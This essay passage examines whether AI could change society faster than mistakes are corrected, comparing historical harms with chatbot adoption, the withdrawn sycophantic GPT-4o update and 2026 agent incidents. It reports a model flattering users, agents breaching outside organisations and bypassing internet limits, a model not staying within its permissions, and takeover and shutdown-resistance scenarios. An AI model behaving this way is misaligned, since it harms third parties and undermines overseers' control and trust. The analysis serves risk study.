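A limit on the speed of adoption could still have reduced exposure in such cases, provided the regulator had independent evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo take the regulator's information as given, but the Ethyl Corporation had obtained the right to approve the Bureau of Mines' manuscripts. A company that can shape what the regulator learns can get the limit raised without changing its own behaviour.

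Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that taxes cannot produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they expect. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited test, then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw the product. This is close to modern drug approval. Such a test could have caught thalidomide if it had included pregnant women, but it would have harmed some of their children unless tests on rabbits had stopped the drug first.

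Countries can also learn from one another, which Gans mentions but leaves out of the model. Kelsey's delay protected Americans largely because West Germans were already taking thalidomide, and the evidence came from their children. Each country has a reason to let others go first, but if they all wait, none learns from use. A planned rollout could share the risk more fairly by starting in a few randomly chosen regions. A delay of a year or two between regions might be enough to reveal a harm that appears at birth, but asbestos cancers take decades to appear, and few governments would withhold a useful product for that long.

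## What fast AI-driven change could remove from correction, and what it could add

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could change society faster than it can correct its mistakes rests on two worries. The first is that AI products such as chatbots will reach most of the population before anyone knows what harm they do. The second is that advanced AI will do so much research that many other new technologies, from drugs to building materials, arrive at about the same time. Surveys and sales figures already provide some evidence about the first, while the second is a forecast about systems that can replace human researchers.

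Both worries rest on the same argument, which has four premises:

1. Societies took years or decades to correct past mistakes about technology.
2. AI shortens the time between a technology's invention and its wide use.
3. The latency of harm, scientific inquiry and lawmaking do not speed up by as much.
4. Nobody can undo some kinds of harm.

If all four are true, harmful technologies will reach more people before anyone withdraws them, and one may do damage that a society cannot recover from.

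### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. About 200 days would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. People would still have thought, learned and held meetings at their usual speed, so history would not simply have taken the same course in less time. They compare this to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

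On that scale, the four years in which West Germans could buy thalidomide would contain as much technological change as the four decades from 1957 to 1997. The seven years between Needleman's study of leaded gasoline and Japan's ban on it would contain seventy years' worth.

Their case that this could happen uses a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They set β at 2.4, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. Research effort must first rise to about 21.5 times today's level for technology to advance ten times as fast. It must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of the usual 4, or about 29-fold over ten years, to keep up that pace as ideas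 become harder to find. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly 620 times today's effort.

They think AI could supply far more than that. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches that of human researchers, it grows fivefold each year for a decade. Under their model, that roughly ten-million-fold increase would produce more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

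The model treats research as pure thought, but faster thinking does not make a clinical trial finish sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this, and expect drug development to speed up less than mathematics or computing. They also try a different model, in which each tenfold increase in effort adds the same amount to the growth rate. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that a century of progress in a decade no longer clearly follows from those assumptions.

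A drug that still has to go through trials would arrive with some evidence about its safety. Products that companies can sell without trials, as they could leaded gasoline, are the greater danger. Suppose a country can thoroughly test 20 new chemicals a year and chemists begin to offer 200. Either 180 go on sale each year without thorough testing, or a queue builds up and the companies in it press for faster approval.

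MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for rapid progress, not that it would be worse than the usual kind. They also reject the view that everything depends on whether the first superhuman AI has aims compatible with ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, comes much closer to that view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that engineers normally learn from failure, but that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. His argument does not depend on rapid adoption, since a single failure would be enough.

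### Dangers that people already knew about

Past delays in correcting harm are weak evidence about the effects of speed if people knew of the danger and chose not to act. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reach that conclusion about disasters such as the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, when some engineers already knew that the shuttle's seals could fail. They blame organisations that discourage bad news and work in a permanent rush. They also reject the idea that AI is too new for the lessons of earlier disasters to apply.

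Leaded gasoline supports their argument, since Clark and Henderson warned about it in the 1920s. One of their own AI examples fits less well. American health organisations used a program to decide which patients needed extra care, and it measured illness by how much each patient's treatment had cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their measure of illness concealed it. Patients could not easily have noticed this harm on their own, so someone had to compare groups, as Needleman did with children's teeth.

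The objection weakens the first premise, but the worry remains. Institutions that failed to act on a known danger over sixty years are unlikely to do better in six years, and the rush that Kroll and colleagues describe would probably get worse.

### How fast people are taking up AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the second premise. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguished in 2025 between deployment, when a company makes a new capability available, and diffusion, when people change how they live and work because of it. Deployment can be almost immediate, but diffusion requires people to learn new habits and organisations to change their rules. American air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious to everyone. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*,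 Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to take decades.

A popular chart shows ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reaching 100 million users in about two months, much faster than earlier services. Narayanan and Kapoor object that some of those services were useless until a person's friends joined, while others required a subscription or an invitation. ChatGPT then grew more slowly and had about 200 million users a year later. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day.

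Later figures show widespread but often shallow use of AI. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million active users in April 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks surveys of the public, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* uses a US Census Bureau survey of firms.

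| Group | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed, any use of generative AI | May 2026 | 62% |
| People surveyed, daily use | May 2026 | About 16% |
| US firms | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Very large US firms in information, finance and professional services | November 2025 to January 2026 | 50 to 60% |

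The figure for daily use is based on the assumption that the one-quarter share of users who report it applies to the same 62 percent. Of the firms that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer parts of the business. The firms expected overall adoption to reach 22 percent within six months.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about workplaces so far, but their case is weaker for the public. From early 2023 to April 2025, ChatGPT's user numbers doubled about once a year, though the counts may define users differently. At that rate, if a product had 100 million users, a harm that takes eight months to show would reach nearly 60 million more people before the first of them fell ill.

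Unlike the five earlier technologies, software can change while people are using it, which user numbers also do not measure. A thalidomide tablet sold in 1960 was much the same as one sold in 1958, but when a company changes a chatbot, every existing user may receive the new version within days. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that new capabilities now reach people immediately, and that most observers did not foresee some of the harm from AI companions. They conclude that institutions should prepare to respond to surprises, which MacAskill and Moorhouse also want.

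Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems can improve their own design. Even then, they expect rules, habits and other obstacles outside the technology to slow its effects. The same obstacles would slow the adoption of drugs or materials that AI had invented. But such obstacles did not stop leaded gasoline from taking over the American market within a decade, because drivers could use it in the cars they already had.

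### A chatbot update withdrawn within days

On Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

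By the definitions used for the five technologies, the detection lag was two or three days and the reversal lag was about one day. OpenAI ran the model on computers it controlled and still had the earlier version. Hardly anyone could have come to depend on the update in three days.

The first warning came before the release, as it had with leaded gasoline. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI released the new version largely because a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it, although people who enjoy flattery are poor judges of whether they are getting too much of it.

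OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including new ways of using people's ratings, its memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they might have caused the problem. OpenAI could restore the old version without first working out how. That is a great advantage of software, but it depends on having a complete earlier version. No government could return a country's fuel, food, medicines and building materials to their state a year earlier while scientists worked out which of them was making people ill.

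The quick rollback is weaker evidence about harms that develop slowly. OpenAI noticed the flattery because the new version was worse than the old one, so it could have missed a fault that both shared. Restoring the old version also could not undo what people had done on the chatbot's advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which describes the update as endorsing harmful statements, came out after a newspaper article about people whom chatbot conversations had sent into a spiral. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which takes much longer to measure than whether they like an answer.

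### How much faster detection could become

AI could also help people discover harm. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026. The model identified 575,000 posts about harm from AI, which the researchers grouped into 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones. Some complaints increased suddenly after an event on a particular platform, while others, such as reports of employers adopting AI too early, grew steadily.

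Two of the researchers checked 100 of the model's decisions. Of the 50 posts it had selected, 15 were not about harm from AI, and Rowe and colleagues relied on a later step to remove such mistakes. Their accuracy figures imply that only one of the 50 posts it had rejected was relevant. But the model rejected more than 5 million posts, so at that rate it would have missed about 100,000 relevant posts, though this estimate is rough because it depends on a single post.

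Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as early signals for other researchers to investigate, partly because Reddit's users are younger, more educated and more often male than the public. Like Britain's Yellow Cards for drugs, the method depends on people noticing a harm and suspecting the right cause. Parents could report a chatbot's dangerous advice this way, but they couldn't have reported that leaded exhaust had lowered a child's test score by four points, because they had no way to know it.

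For hidden harms like that, AI could search existing records, such as the case notes and membership lists that were decisive in earlier cases. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI researchers to reuse data and design better experiments. But no analysis can find a disease before it has developed.

If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would have to detect harm in a tenth of the time to keep up. The table, which includes the pregnancy drug DES, compares that target with the shortest detection time that latency would have allowed.

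| Technology | Detection lag | A tenth of that | Minimum set by latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | 4 years | 5 months | 8 months |
| DDT in farming | 22 to 24 years | About 2 years | About 2 years |
| Leaded gasoline | 56 years | Just under 6 years | Up to 8 years |
| DES | 30 to 33 years | About 3 years | 14 to 22 years |
| Asbestos, cancer | 76 to 85 years | About 8 years | 20 to 40 years |

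Perfect research would have met the target for DDT, come fairly close for thalidomide and leaded gasoline, and missed by a wide margin for DES and asbestos. The third premise is therefore strong for slow diseases and much weaker for harms that scientists could have found sooner by looking. Real research would not reach these minimums, because it depends on someone having kept records and being free to publish what they show.

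### Comparison groups when everything changes at once

Detecting these harms depended on several conditions that rapid change could weaken, including having unexposed people for comparison. Chatbots still have many non-users. With 62 percent of people using them, a simple comparison of users and non-users is about 94 percent as informative as it would be if exactly half did, which is the ideal. Researchers who begin collecting data now could have a useful baseline even if nearly everyone later uses AI. The comparison is imperfect because people choose whether to use chatbots, and those who don't may still have teachers or doctors who do.

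Software companies can also create comparison groups deliberately, by giving a new version to some users and keeping others on the old one. OpenAI did this before the April update but did not measure the right thing. Keeping a randomly chosen group on an old version for a year could reveal effects that take months to appear, at little cost. But only the developer can run such a test, and the people in the group might object to missing the improvements.

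Frequent updates also make slow harms harder to study. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about its first year, so each version lasted roughly two months. If a harm takes a year to appear, the version that caused it will be replaced before anyone can study it. The developer can then say that the current version is different, as asbestos companies said about their cleaner factories. AI developers rarely keep a design stable for long. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that people understand complex systems such as nuclear plants least just after a major change and learn more as they gain experience with a stable design.

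When many products arrive together, it is also harder to tell which one is causing harm. Ratcliffe could rule out dieldrin as the first cause of thin eggshells because farmers adopted it about eight years after the thinning began. If DDT and dieldrin had arrived at ten times the pace, the gap would have been about ten months. Peregrines usually lay one clutch a year, so scientists could hardly have used old eggs to tell the two insecticides apart. They could still have fed each chemical to captive birds, but they would have had many more chemicals to test. Introducing products at different times in different places would help, which is one reason to favour the small experiments that Gans recommends.

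### Investigators and judges

Developers hold much of the evidence about AI, including conversations, test results and old versions of each model. Outsiders have to rely on what is public. Rowe and colleagues used public posts, but even they all worked at Google or did the research there, and they sorted the posts with a Google model. They still published a long list of complaints about AI, much as Doll had published unwelcome results about asbestos.

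AI could greatly increase the number of investigators, if universities and regulators can afford to use it and trust the results. But a regulator that had to rent AI researchers from the company it was investigating would depend on that company nearly as much as officials once depended on Kehoe's laboratory.

Correction also requires that people can still judge a technology after it has affected them. Lobotomy damaged this ability in patients, but their doctors and families could still see the change. AI could affect the judgement of patients, doctors and officials at the same time. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that AI will produce persuasive arguments for false claims, and that people who fear manipulation will also ignore good arguments. They still expect AI to improve people's reasoning overall, through better fact-checking and forecasts.

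In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. A chatbot that can change beliefs for that long could be dangerous. But later work suggested that GPT-4 persuaded people mainly by presenting relevant facts, and there are fewer facts to support a falsehood.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that competition will favour honest models because users prefer them. People who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it, which is evidence against that assumption, at least in the short term, though the public backlash after its release supports the assumption.

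### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The dates of these incidents show how soon developers and the public learned that something had gone wrong.

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) describes another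 incident at OpenAI on 20 September.

| Incident | Occurred | Developer discovered its role | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models and three organisations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | By 25 September | By 25 September |

These delays are days or months, while the first report of harm from the 462 withdrawn medicines typically took years. The difference is mostly because a break-in is a single event that leaves records on the victim's computers, more like a factory explosion than a slow disease. The table also omits incidents that nobody has discovered or disclosed.

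Even so, the developers were not always the first to know. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI realised its agents were involved. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents may have gone undisclosed for three months or more. An agent can do a lot in that time, and a victim with poorer records than Hugging Face might not have noticed the attack.

### Whether developers and governments can stop

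After the July attack, OpenAI took a two-week pause from some of the training that prepared its latest models for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

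OpenAI went further in September, saying by the 25th that it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. Press Trust of India connects this pause with the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) connects it with events over the summer. On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

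These decisions show that a leading developer can stop work on a valuable product, at least for a while. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is the stronger example, because OpenAI acted on test results before any customer had the model. In that respect, the decision resembles Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, but OpenAI was judging its own product and could reverse the decision.

The training pauses are harder to interpret. The September incident occurred after OpenAI had resumed its largest run, so the first pause had not solved the problem. Both pauses were voluntary, and the company decided when its safeguards were good enough. Neither shows whether a developer would withdraw a model that millions of people and thousands of firms depended on. Withdrawal can also hurt users. Rowe and colleagues found growing numbers of posts from people grieving for discontinued AI companions. A developer also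 cannot recall a model after publishing the files needed to run it, because anyone may have made a copy.

One company's pause also does little if its rivals continue. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes governments avoiding AI regulation for the same reason, because they fear falling behind another country. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, though it did not become law. Abiri thinks giving up safety rules won't even keep a country ahead for long, since the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. With so small a gap, it would also be hard for one country to remove a dangerous capability from the world.

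Governments also work to fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA's advisers met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason was a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. Shortening the notice period would save time but give critics less time to prepare.

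Governments can avoid some of this delay by agreeing in advance on when to stop. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, favour the regulatory sandboxes in the European Union's AI Act. In a sandbox, a company tries out an AI system under official supervision before selling it, and the authorities can suspend or end the trial if it threatens health, safety or people's rights. When they wrote, the Act required every member state to have a sandbox by August 2026. Officials could stop a product in a sandbox without needing a new law or facing resistance from millions of users. But sandboxes, like any short trial, will miss harms that develop slowly.

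Eguiluz and colleagues also point to aviation, where the chance of a fatal accident fell from 1 in 25,000 departures in 1959 to 1 in 29 million in recent years. They credit regulation, although better aircraft must have helped. The improvement took about six decades. Each crash in that time affected a limited number of people, and investigators could study it before many more aircraft failed in the same way.

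### Harms that nobody can undo

The fourth premise is true of individuals, as thalidomide and lobotomy showed. But in each of the five cases, enough people remained unharmed to recognise the mistake and stop it. Parson makes a similar qualification about pollution. He thinks regulators usually catch up with familiar risks, but counts this as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse first.

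Yudkowsky fears a failure that leaves nobody alive to correct it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add cases in which people survive but lose the power to change course. A dictator now depends on soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. If machines did those jobs and always obeyed, a government could keep harmful policies in place long after everyone understood the harm, and better records and faster research would make no difference.

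Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that events of this kind are likely. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They also think developers can keep AI under control by limiting what it can do, even if it has the wrong aims. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against the claim about control, because agents affected outside organisations during tests that their developers had intended to contain. But OpenAI was able to shut down the training run involved in the September incident. Neither fact is much evidence about a system capable enough to resist shutdown, the case Yudkowsky has in mind.
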